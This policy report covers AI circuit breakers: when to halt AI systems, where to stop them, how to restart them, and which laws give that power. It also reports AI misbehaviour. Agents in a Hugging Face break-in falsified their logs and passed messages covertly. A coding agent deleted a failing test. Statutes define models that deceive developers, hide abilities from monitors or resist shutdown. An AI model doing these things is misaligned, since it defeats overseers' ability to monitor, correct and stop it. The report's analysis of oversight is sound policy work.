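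In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well a set of criteria could catch all of these. They studied when an incident calls for international coordination rather than when to pause a system, but both decisions depend on recognising a serious event in time. Their procedure starts by establishing whether AI was a cause. It then immediately escalates three kinds of event, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other events, the steps are to group incidents with a common cause, assess their severity, and check whether a near miss revealed a fault that other systems share.

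The researchers applied the procedure to ten incidents. It escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign.

Harms that build up slowly were harder to catch. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image alone might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, so a trigger based only on single events would never trip. The procedure caught the incident because it assessed the images together. DORA, an EU financial-sector regulation, already requires banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

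Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A breaker that tripped whenever such cases existed would never reset. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal rate and acting on abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would then have to use the same categories and measure continuously, whereas they now publish occasional snapshots.

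Ten incidents are too few to show how often these criteria would fail, and the researchers had to make judgement calls. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harms reached "severe" in any single category on their numerical scale, yet the researchers escalated both. Another team could reasonably have decided otherwise. A human committee can tolerate that ambiguity, but software that must decide within seconds needs a more precise rule.

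### What companies have to report

The closest thing in current law to an agreed trigger for an AI circuit breaker is the definition of an incident that companies must report. Reporting an incident does not stop the system, but the report may be the first evidence an official receives. The main rules differ in which incidents they cover and how quickly companies must report them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
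|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model's deception of its developer to defeat controls | Closely similar to California's definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
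| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

The California definition comes from a California State Assembly summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadlines and explains that the 15 days run from discovery. All these deadlines are far too slow for a circuit breaker. Even New York's 72 hours is 288 times as long as a 15-minute trading halt. A company therefore needs its own, faster triggers, and it can report the incident after one trips.

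The laws also mostly apply only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but cannot see what the thief does next. Under SB 53, it has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The legislature added that condition to the provisions on theft and loss of control in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, because the reports are meant to help prevent an epidemic.

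Gomez and colleagues identify deception of the developer as the only kind of incident in SB 53 or the EU Act that clearly does not require confirmed harm. The deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception does not count. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer would probably have to argue that agents that falsified their own records were deceiving OpenAI in this sense.

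California and Illinois both set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is precise but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below it. The EU's standard of "serious harm" to health covers smaller events but gives developers no number to measure. DORA sets several moderate numeric thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or losses above €100,000.

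Some legal tests take too long to apply in an emergency. *California SB 53* (2025) excludes harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A company may need weeks to determine whether it did. That delay is acceptable for a law that assigns duties and penalties, but a circuit breaker has to trip based on what the company can observe at the time.

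Recent proposals would give officials more power but barely define when they could use it. California's November recommendations would allow a shutdown in an "emergency", and the outline of a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, refers to a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither summary specifies what evidence would be enough. Lawmakers may still specify this when they write the bills, as the AI Kill Switch Act does by tying orders to listed incidents.

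The Bureau of AI also reports that an updated version of the federal FRONTIER Act would introduce civil penalties for near misses. Companies that could be fined for having a near miss would have a reason not to look for them. Under international aviation rules, investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. A penalty for hiding near misses would fit that approach better.

More reports will also mean more work for the officials who receive them. According to *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California still has to decide how to sort incident reports as it implements SB 53. If officials treat every report as equally urgent, serious ones may wait behind trivial ones.

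### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose one in a million sessions with an AI system involves a serious event, and a detector catches 99% of these events but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it will almost certainly catch the one serious event, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless sessions. Any given alarm therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real.

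A service with 100 million sessions a day would have about 100,000 false alarms a day, or more than one a second. If each alarm shut down the whole service, it would never run.

A detector that catches 99% of serious events misses far fewer than one that catches 80%, but both raise 1,000 false alarms. To reduce the false alarms to 100, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01%.

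Adding a second check is often easier than building a better detector. Suppose a separate system reviews every flagged session, confirming 99% of the real events and wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms. About 10 false alarms then remain for each true one. If an equally accurate human reviews the remaining alarms, any alarm they confirm is probably real.

| After this step | True alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Chance that an alarm is real |
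|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| Human review | 0.97 | 0.1 | 91% |

These chances limit how strong a response each alarm can justify. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and *C* the loss that the response would cause. Responding makes sense on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. After the first detector, *H* must be more than about 1,000 times *C*. After the second check, it must be more than about 11 times *C*, and after human review it needs to be only slightly more than *C*.

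A breaker can therefore start with a minor step, such as pausing one session for a few minutes while the second check runs. About 1,000 users would wait needlessly for each serious event, which is tolerable if the pause might prevent a disaster. If the second check confirms the alarm, the developer can suspend the account or cut off the agent's access to outside tools. A person would usually decide whether to shut down the whole service, unless the potential harm is so large and so fast that even a small chance of it outweighs the disruption.

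At 100 million sessions a day, human reviewers would receive about 1,100 cases. At ten minutes per case, the company would need about 23 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large developer could afford. Without the second check, reviewers would receive about 100,000 cases, and the company would need roughly 2,100 people.

The calculation assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. If both checks use the same misleading transcript, they may both be wrong. A second check that wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms would leave 500 false alarms for each serious event. The second check is therefore better if it uses different evidence, such as network records instead of the model's account of what it did.

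An alarm from the same detector can justify a stronger response where serious events are more common. If one in 1,000 sessions in a hacking test includes an escape attempt, about half of the detector's alarms will be real. Developers could reasonably use stricter automatic breakers for such tests than for a public chatbot.

The total number of alarms can be informative even when single alarms are not. If a service normally has 1,000 false alarms per million sessions, and they occur independently, chance alone will usually move that number by only about 30 either way, so it would be very unlikely to cause a rise to 1,300. An update might have made the model dangerous or only confused the detector, but either would be worth investigating. The total is more like a stock index than any single alarm is, but it would miss a catastrophe that takes place in one session.

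### Automatic pauses and decisions by people

An automatic breaker trips quickly, and no one can argue for an exception. A person can consider context but may hesitate or have an interest in the result. American exchanges also halt trading in single stocks at their discretion, and Zechman, in *Why can't I trade?*, found signs that these halts reflect the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as the stated aim of limiting volatility. An AI company deciding whether to interrupt its most profitable product would be more tempted to put its own interests first.

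Predictable rules have a weakness too, since people can plan around them. In some of the models Sifat and Mohamad review, it is better to give the regulator some discretion or make halts partly random, so that traders cannot be sure when one will come.

Stock exchanges automatically pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and does not move back within 15 seconds. An AI circuit breaker could similarly hold one agent's actions briefly and pause the agent only if the warning signs persist. This would not suit actions that do irreversible damage in a second, which the software would have to block outright.

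Gruetzemacher divides responses to a loss of control by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest stay within a single data centre and include sandboxing (confining a system to a closed environment) and limiting how fast a system can make decisions. Stronger ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network. The most extreme cut off power and other critical infrastructure, which could affect medical care, food and water for billions of people. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would be a catastrophe. However, Gruetzemacher suggests that a breaker with a very extreme threshold might be useful if people have lost the ability to respond.

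Gruetzemacher would keep automatic breakers mainly for accidents. If an AI system is actively resisting control, the response would escalate from closer monitoring and isolation to network and infrastructure shutdowns, with each step requiring approval from a higher authority than the last.

This division depends on knowing which kind of event is happening, and Gruetzemacher's framework leaves detection and verification to others. The framework also allows for cases where many AI systems fall into coordinated behaviour that looks hostile, though none of them intends it. In the first minutes, an operator may be unable to tell this from deliberate resistance. One solution is to start the same automatic pause in both cases but require a person to rule out deliberate resistance before the system restarts. Pauses after accidental events would then last longer than necessary.

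Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged or compromised breaker disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. This protects against an AI system that tries to disable its own breaker. But it also lets saboteurs take a service offline by attacking the breaker or feeding it false alarms. A hospital or electricity company that relies on the service would need a backup that works without the AI, because an unnecessary disconnection could be dangerous.

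## How a running AI system is stopped and restarted

A trigger determines when to stop an AI system but doesn't specify where to stop it. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and run on computers rented from a third, so there is rarely a single switch that stops all of it.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model's output, the interfaces that connect the agent to tools and outside services, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. The agent program is the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests.

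Suppose a medical wholesaler uses an agent to restock its warehouse. The agent reads stock levels from a database, sends orders to suppliers and updates the database. It starts at 9:20 and places one order a minute, but it mistakes boxes for single items and orders far too much. By the time an employee notices at 10:00, the agent has sent 40 orders for five products each and changed 200 stock records. The model has requested six more orders, which are waiting in the agent program.

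| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model provider | New requests from the model | The program sends the six waiting orders |
| Interfaces to tools | The wholesaler | Whatever the revoked password allowed, such as ordering | Database edits, if they use a different password |
| The program's server | The wholesaler or a cloud company | The program, along with any waiting orders stored there | The model keeps serving other customers, and the program can start again elsewhere |
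| The model's servers | The model provider | The model, for everyone who relies on those servers | The program sends the six waiting orders |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator, if the chips allow it | Any model running on them | The program, on its own server, sends the six waiting orders |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Every machine that loses power | Anything in another building, which may include the program |

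None of these halts cancels the 40 orders or reverses the 200 changes. Staff have to call the suppliers and correct the database themselves.

The wholesaler's quickest option is to revoke the agent's passwords, which it can do without asking anyone. It should revoke them all at the same time. If it blocks only the agent's access to the ordering system, the agent may go on to record six deliveries that will never arrive. The agent may also retry a failed connection or use another route, as ordinary software often does.

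The model provider can cut off only the wholesaler or shut down the servers for every customer who relies on them, but neither action stops the six waiting orders from going out.

Halting the processors is mostly an idea for the future. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, not whether the chips keep running. Perez describes proposals for chips that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation, so a model would stop if the authorisation lapsed. With daily renewal, a halt could take up to 24 hours. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls built into chips as lacking even working prototypes, but identifies no technological obstacle to data-centre-level controls.

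In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have been another way to interrupt them as a group. Capable systems may also resist attempts to interrupt them, so Perez argues that a stop should rely on controls the agent cannot alter or disable.

If the fault lies in the model, the wholesaler can protect only itself, and other customers' agents may be making the same mistake. Perez therefore wants everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop a system to be bound by a plan agreed before it goes into use. Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. When antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm, a participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to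 do". Some companies already ask AI vendors for a contractual right to stop a system, as a technology lawyer explains in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. They cannot just switch the system off themselves because it no longer runs on their premises.

### From slowing a service to shutting it down

Most faults do not call for a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring graded controls that match how severe and immediate the risk is.

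The mildest intervention is to slow the service down. The wholesaler's agent sent 40 orders, one a minute, before anyone noticed, and would have sent only four in that time if it had been limited to one every ten minutes. Slowing a system gives people time to react, but it does little good if a single action, such as deleting a patient's only record, can cause the harm.

A stronger measure is to disable one feature or suspend one account. The wholesaler could stop the agent from placing orders but still let it answer questions about stock. A provider could suspend a customer who uses its model for hacking without affecting other customers. Suspending one customer requires the provider to tell users apart, which Anthropic could not do when it had to withdraw two models from everybody in June 2026.

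Withdrawing a model takes that version out of service for all users. The developer may be able to move them to a backup or an earlier version, which is one of the options in the AI Kill Switch Act. An earlier version helps only if it is free of the same fault and still works with the customers' software.

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Closing a public chatbot while letting staff keep using the model would not have met that definition.

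Perez also suggests delaying when some actions become final. If the wholesaler's system held each order for 30 minutes, 30 of the 40 orders would still be easy to cancel at 10:00. The delay would also hold up urgent medicines, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

Stop controls can be misused. In a case Perez cites, an agent followed instructions from a stranger who had changed their display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Software outside the agent should therefore check who sent a stop command and whether they have the authority to give it. Physical equipment may need a stop control without this check. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat, the only person in the kitchen may be a child with no account, so Perez would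 require a manual control that anyone can use.

### Reaching a safe state

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term. In practice, a safe state is one in which a stopped system can remain without causing further harm.

Cutting the power immediately does not always make a system safe. A chemical plant may hold material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants widely use standardised emergency shutdown systems. These systems take sensor readings and close valves in a planned order. Similarly, when American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

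A stopped system can become dangerous later. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, relying on both hand brakes and air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

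For the wholesaler's agent, a safe state would mean that no orders are waiting, the passwords no longer work, and someone has completed or undone every half-finished database edit. Staff would also have a list of orders to cancel. If they shut down the server first, they might miss an order that went out before the database recorded it. They would do better to revoke the passwords, delete the waiting orders, copy the logs and then stop the program. Perez notes that neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies an order for its measures.

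Hospitals and utilities have more to lose from an abrupt halt. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants would need days to recover. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. If a developer withdraws a model that many hospitals use, they all lose it at once and cannot easily help one another. Having a second AI supplier does not help if its product runs on the same model.

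Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. This would cost less than duplicating their normal service. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will more readily authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so a minimum service could also make a necessary halt more likely.

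### Preserving the logs and the weights

Staff can use logs to see what a system did and what they have to undo. The wholesaler could restore the previous night's copy of its database, but this would also erase every correct change its employees made that morning. With a log of the agent's 200 edits, it can reverse those edits without losing the employees' changes.

Investigators need the weights to reproduce the fault and check that a repair removes it. They also need the agent's instructions, settings and list of tools, because the same model may behave well in a different set-up. The office of Congressman Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, says the bill would preserve such records "so we actually learn from failures".

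A company can store the weights without running the model, but it still has to guard them against theft. It should keep the logs where the agent cannot change them, since some agents in the July incident falsified theirs. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs, so staff should copy them first. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

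### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer can halt a model only on computers it controls, or where a contract allows it to. For a closed-weight model, that may cover nearly all the computers running the model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, warn users and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working. Stolen weights will also keep working, as will derivatives that customers run on their own servers.

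Barnett and colleagues consider it very hard to prevent the use of powerful model weights once the public or malicious actors have them. They see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of risky open models, but they give their lowest readiness rating to models that run only on particular hardware and to restrictions on consumer computers. A data centre operator could still halt a large model that needs many processors if it knows which customer is running it, but a small model on a laptop is practically impossible to stop.

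The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns hosted models. It covers companies that offer a model through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". It is unclear whether a download would count. A free model might also never earn enough to reach the bill's revenue threshold. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights, so the coverage could change.

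Open weights also make some halts easier. A hospital that runs its own copy controls both the agent program and the model, and can stop either without asking a provider. It can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it from everyone else. But if the hospital ignores a warning about a dangerous fault, the developer cannot switch off the hospital's copy.

### Testing the stop before an emergency

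A stop that nobody has practised can fail because the emergency password has expired, the employee who knows the procedure has left, or staff misread an alarm. In 2014, a toxic release killed four workers at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms sounded in the control room, but staff blamed a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes.

People may also fail to use a stop that is within reach. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest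 that a working button is not enough if people do not think to press it.

A drill should therefore test the people as well as the controls. The wholesaler could have its agent send dummy orders to a test inbox. It could then raise an alarm without warning and measure the time until the last order arrives. The inbox would be better evidence of when the agent stopped than the agent's status page. Staff could then restore the database and work for a few hours without the agent. A model provider should also measure how long it takes to disable a feature everywhere. According to Perez, Microsoft's internal standard already asks its developers to document this.

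A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in five still has about a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row (0.8^12). Companies can test passwords and alerts automatically every day, and save full drills for the parts that need people. They should run the first drills on a copy of the system, because a drill can disrupt a live service.

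The AI Kill Switch Act would not require drills, but Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could include drills. Companies also need to act on what they learn. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw little response and climbed out onto the track. Something similar happened at another station ten years later, and investigators suspected that failure to apply the lessons from 2013 had contributed. One such lesson for AI is to tell users promptly when a system is being halted.

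### Bringing the system back

Restarting too early can repeat the harm. Suppose the wholesaler restores its database to 9:20 and switches the agent back on. Stock levels look low again, so even a repaired agent orders goods that are already on their way. Before restarting the agent, staff have to cancel or record the earlier orders and delete the six that were waiting.

Aviation has a well-developed restart procedure. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed its software and regulators reviewed the design and the pilots' training. Each aircraft then had to receive the required corrections before flying again. The fleet's return depended on proof that the corrections had removed the risk. Perez points out that the grounding order set no return date and did not require investigators to finish first.

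That proof is harder to get for an AI model, because a repair may block the request that exposed a fault but miss a slightly different one. The operator should at least show that it can reproduce the fault in the preserved version, that the repaired version passes the same test and close variations of it, and that the monitoring and the stop both work. The operator should also account for other copies with the same fault.

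The wholesaler's own managers can judge this evidence for its ordering agent. For a model with millions of users, someone independent should review it, because the developer loses money every day the model is offline. If a public authority ordered the halt, Perez wants the order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them, but the AI Kill Switch Act specifies neither.

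Service can then return in stages. Gruetzemacher recommends starting in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For the wholesaler, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff need to see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Work on a copy of the database, with no outside connections | The agent no longer confuses boxes with single items |
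| Suggestions only | Read live stock levels and propose orders | The proposals match what experienced staff would order |
| Approved orders | Send orders that an employee has approved | No serious errors in an agreed number of orders |
| Limited service | Send small orders alone, at a reduced rate | The monitoring and the stop both work in a live drill |
| Normal service | Work at full speed | Continued monitoring, with a return to an earlier stage if the fault reappears |

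The length of each stage should depend on how many tasks the system completes, not on how many days pass. If a fault affects one task in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. A service that handles a million tasks a day could reach 30,000 by reopening to 3% of its traffic for one day. The wholesaler's agent would take much longer, and might have to rely more on tests with simulated orders.

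Hospitals may need a model back sooner than anyone else, but they would also suffer most if the repair failed. If their backup procedures are working, they can wait until users with less at stake have tried the repaired version. If patients are already being harmed because the model is offline, it may be safer to reconnect hospitals first, with staff approving every action the model takes.

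## Who may order an AI system to stop

Few laws give anyone the power to halt a running AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act.

### Powers, duties and built-in stops

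Perez distinguishes three kinds of requirement. A public power lets an authority order a halt. A private duty requires a company to halt a system in certain circumstances, whether or not an official has asked. A built-in capacity requires the developer to design the system so that someone can stop it. A law that requires only a built-in capacity may leave officials with no right to use it.

The figure of seven out of forty somewhat exaggerates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which have no legal force. Of the remaining eighteen, seven have a binding requirement. But only three of the seven (the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws) provide for stopping the AI system itself. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it.

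Twelve American states have passed chatbot laws that require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services but don't require them to end the conversation. Under California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, a chatbot would have had to stop replying after a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would have been a full circuit breaker, with a stated trigger, a pause and a condition for resuming, although the moderator would have worked for the company.

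### Who can stop a system in the European Union

Suppose an EU hospital uses a high-risk AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the system starts ranking stroke patients too low. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, several people could stop it, each in a different way.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that put the system on the market, to build in a "stop" button or something similar. The hospital employee who oversees the system can press it, but no public authority can.

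The hospital is a "deployer" under the Act, and Article 26 requires it to suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions may put people at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices unsafe products. The hospital may struggle to recognise the risk, because the provider wrote the instructions and the hospital cannot inspect the model. It can suspend only its own use, so other hospitals may keep using the same faulty rankings.

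The provider must fix, disable, withdraw or recall a system if it has reason to think that the system violates the Act. The market surveillance authority can also order the provider to do so, but may give it up to 15 working days, which is a long time in an emergency department. The authority can itself ban or recall the system only if the provider's response is inadequate. Article 82 also gives the authority power over systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. These powers could remove the triage system from every hospital, since the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that is already in use.

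A separate rule for general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act, lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding stop rule that applies to general-purpose models themselves. Article 93 covers whether a model is on the market and does not set up an emergency procedure for the companies whose computers run it.

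The Act mostly specifies whom these parties must notify. It does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, and the duty to act can fall on a company poorly placed to carry it out. For example, if a software firm substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, the firm becomes the provider. The original company may still run the underlying model, but its remaining duty to cooperate mainly covers helping the new provider show compliance.

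### Public stop powers in Asia and California

The table lists the halts that a public authority can compel under the seven binding instruments.

| Law | Who can compel a halt | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | National market surveillance authority | After it finds a risk, usually giving the company time to act first | The system's sale or use |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | A general-purpose model's availability |
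| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | State agencies | After a serious incident, when necessary | The AI system |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 35 | State AI authority | When it finds a risk of serious harm | Systems older than the law, during a transition period |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | The AI system |
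| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a violation | The company's unlawful conduct, which may mean its service |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators | When a provider refuses to correct a violation, or in serious cases | The service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Regulators | When a provider refuses to correct a violation, or in serious cases | The service |
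| California's AI Transparency Act | A court, if a public lawyer sues | When a licensee keeps using a system after losing its licence | That licensee's use |

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. Under Article 12, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension, whether or not the company has met these duties. Article 35 is stronger because it allows a halt before any incident, but it covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026. It expires after 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. From September 2027, officials will have to wait for an incident before they can order a halt.

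Korea's older law lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't require companies to build in an emergency shutdown. The minister can only recommend it. When an agency head requests a shutdown, the company must comply unless it has "good cause" not to, and a company that never built the function might argue that this is good cause. The law also doesn't name a lead agency, so two ministries could send conflicting requests, or each could assume the other was handling the problem. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds duties to manage risk and oversee systems, but its only provision on emergency shutdown is for funding research into it.

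China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it. The 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate human interaction also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and store the relevant records. Perez says this is the only rule in force that even partly settles what a company must preserve when it stops a system.

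In California, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. When a model deceives its developer, SB 53 requires only a report, not a halt.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

No American law written for AI lets an official stop a running system. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power specifically for stopping AI systems.

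The bill before the U.S. Congress would cover companies that let others use an AI system above two thresholds, $100 million in computing power and $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold counts what a company and its affiliates earned from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses would be exempt.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If each model counts as a separate technology, one released in January has no revenue from the previous year, however capable it is. Counting a developer's models together would avoid this. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the question when updating the definitions, with the first update due within 90 days of enactment.

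Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The bill defines this as any of four events that happen outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
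- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second event requires harm, and its thresholds are far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth is the broadest, and it is not limited to the bill's examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued an unintended goal too, and on that reading every large developer would have covered incidents all the time.

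The exclusion for testing creates the opposite problem. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being "structured" once the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI could reply that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. Lawmakers could resolve both points by covering internal models and limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

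### From the order to the courtroom

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their approval or a court's. The order could require any of the four measures above, as long as it was proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

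The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, confirm that it had complied with the order, and tell users how the order might affect them. Homeland Security would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to respond. An unanswered request would count as denied. The company could also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill gives the court no deadline.

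Suppose a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model receives a shutdown order at noon on a Monday. If it files its request at noon on Wednesday, it may not get an answer until the following Monday. By then it would have lost about $190 million in revenue.

After notice and a hearing, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A minor or technical violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Even the higher fine might not deter the largest companies. It adds up to $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying a shutdown order than it would pay in fines for ignoring it. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few companies would openly defy a court order.

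The bill has not advanced since Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Republican Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it does not pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because he will chair the House Democratic Caucus and Democrats will control the House. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of December, and that states could strengthen its rules.

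The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence that voters support letting a cabinet secretary use it.

The Bureau of AI's summary of the SAFE AI Act outline suggests that officials could act before an incident, but the AI Kill Switch Act requires them to first find that one has occurred.

### Proposals in California and the United Kingdom

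California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances the shutdown duty extended to companies that operate large computing clusters, which could have helped when a developer was unable or unwilling to act. The shutdown clause itself gave no official the power to order a halt. According to Perez, no American proposal before the AI Kill Switch Act would have let officials intervene in a running system.

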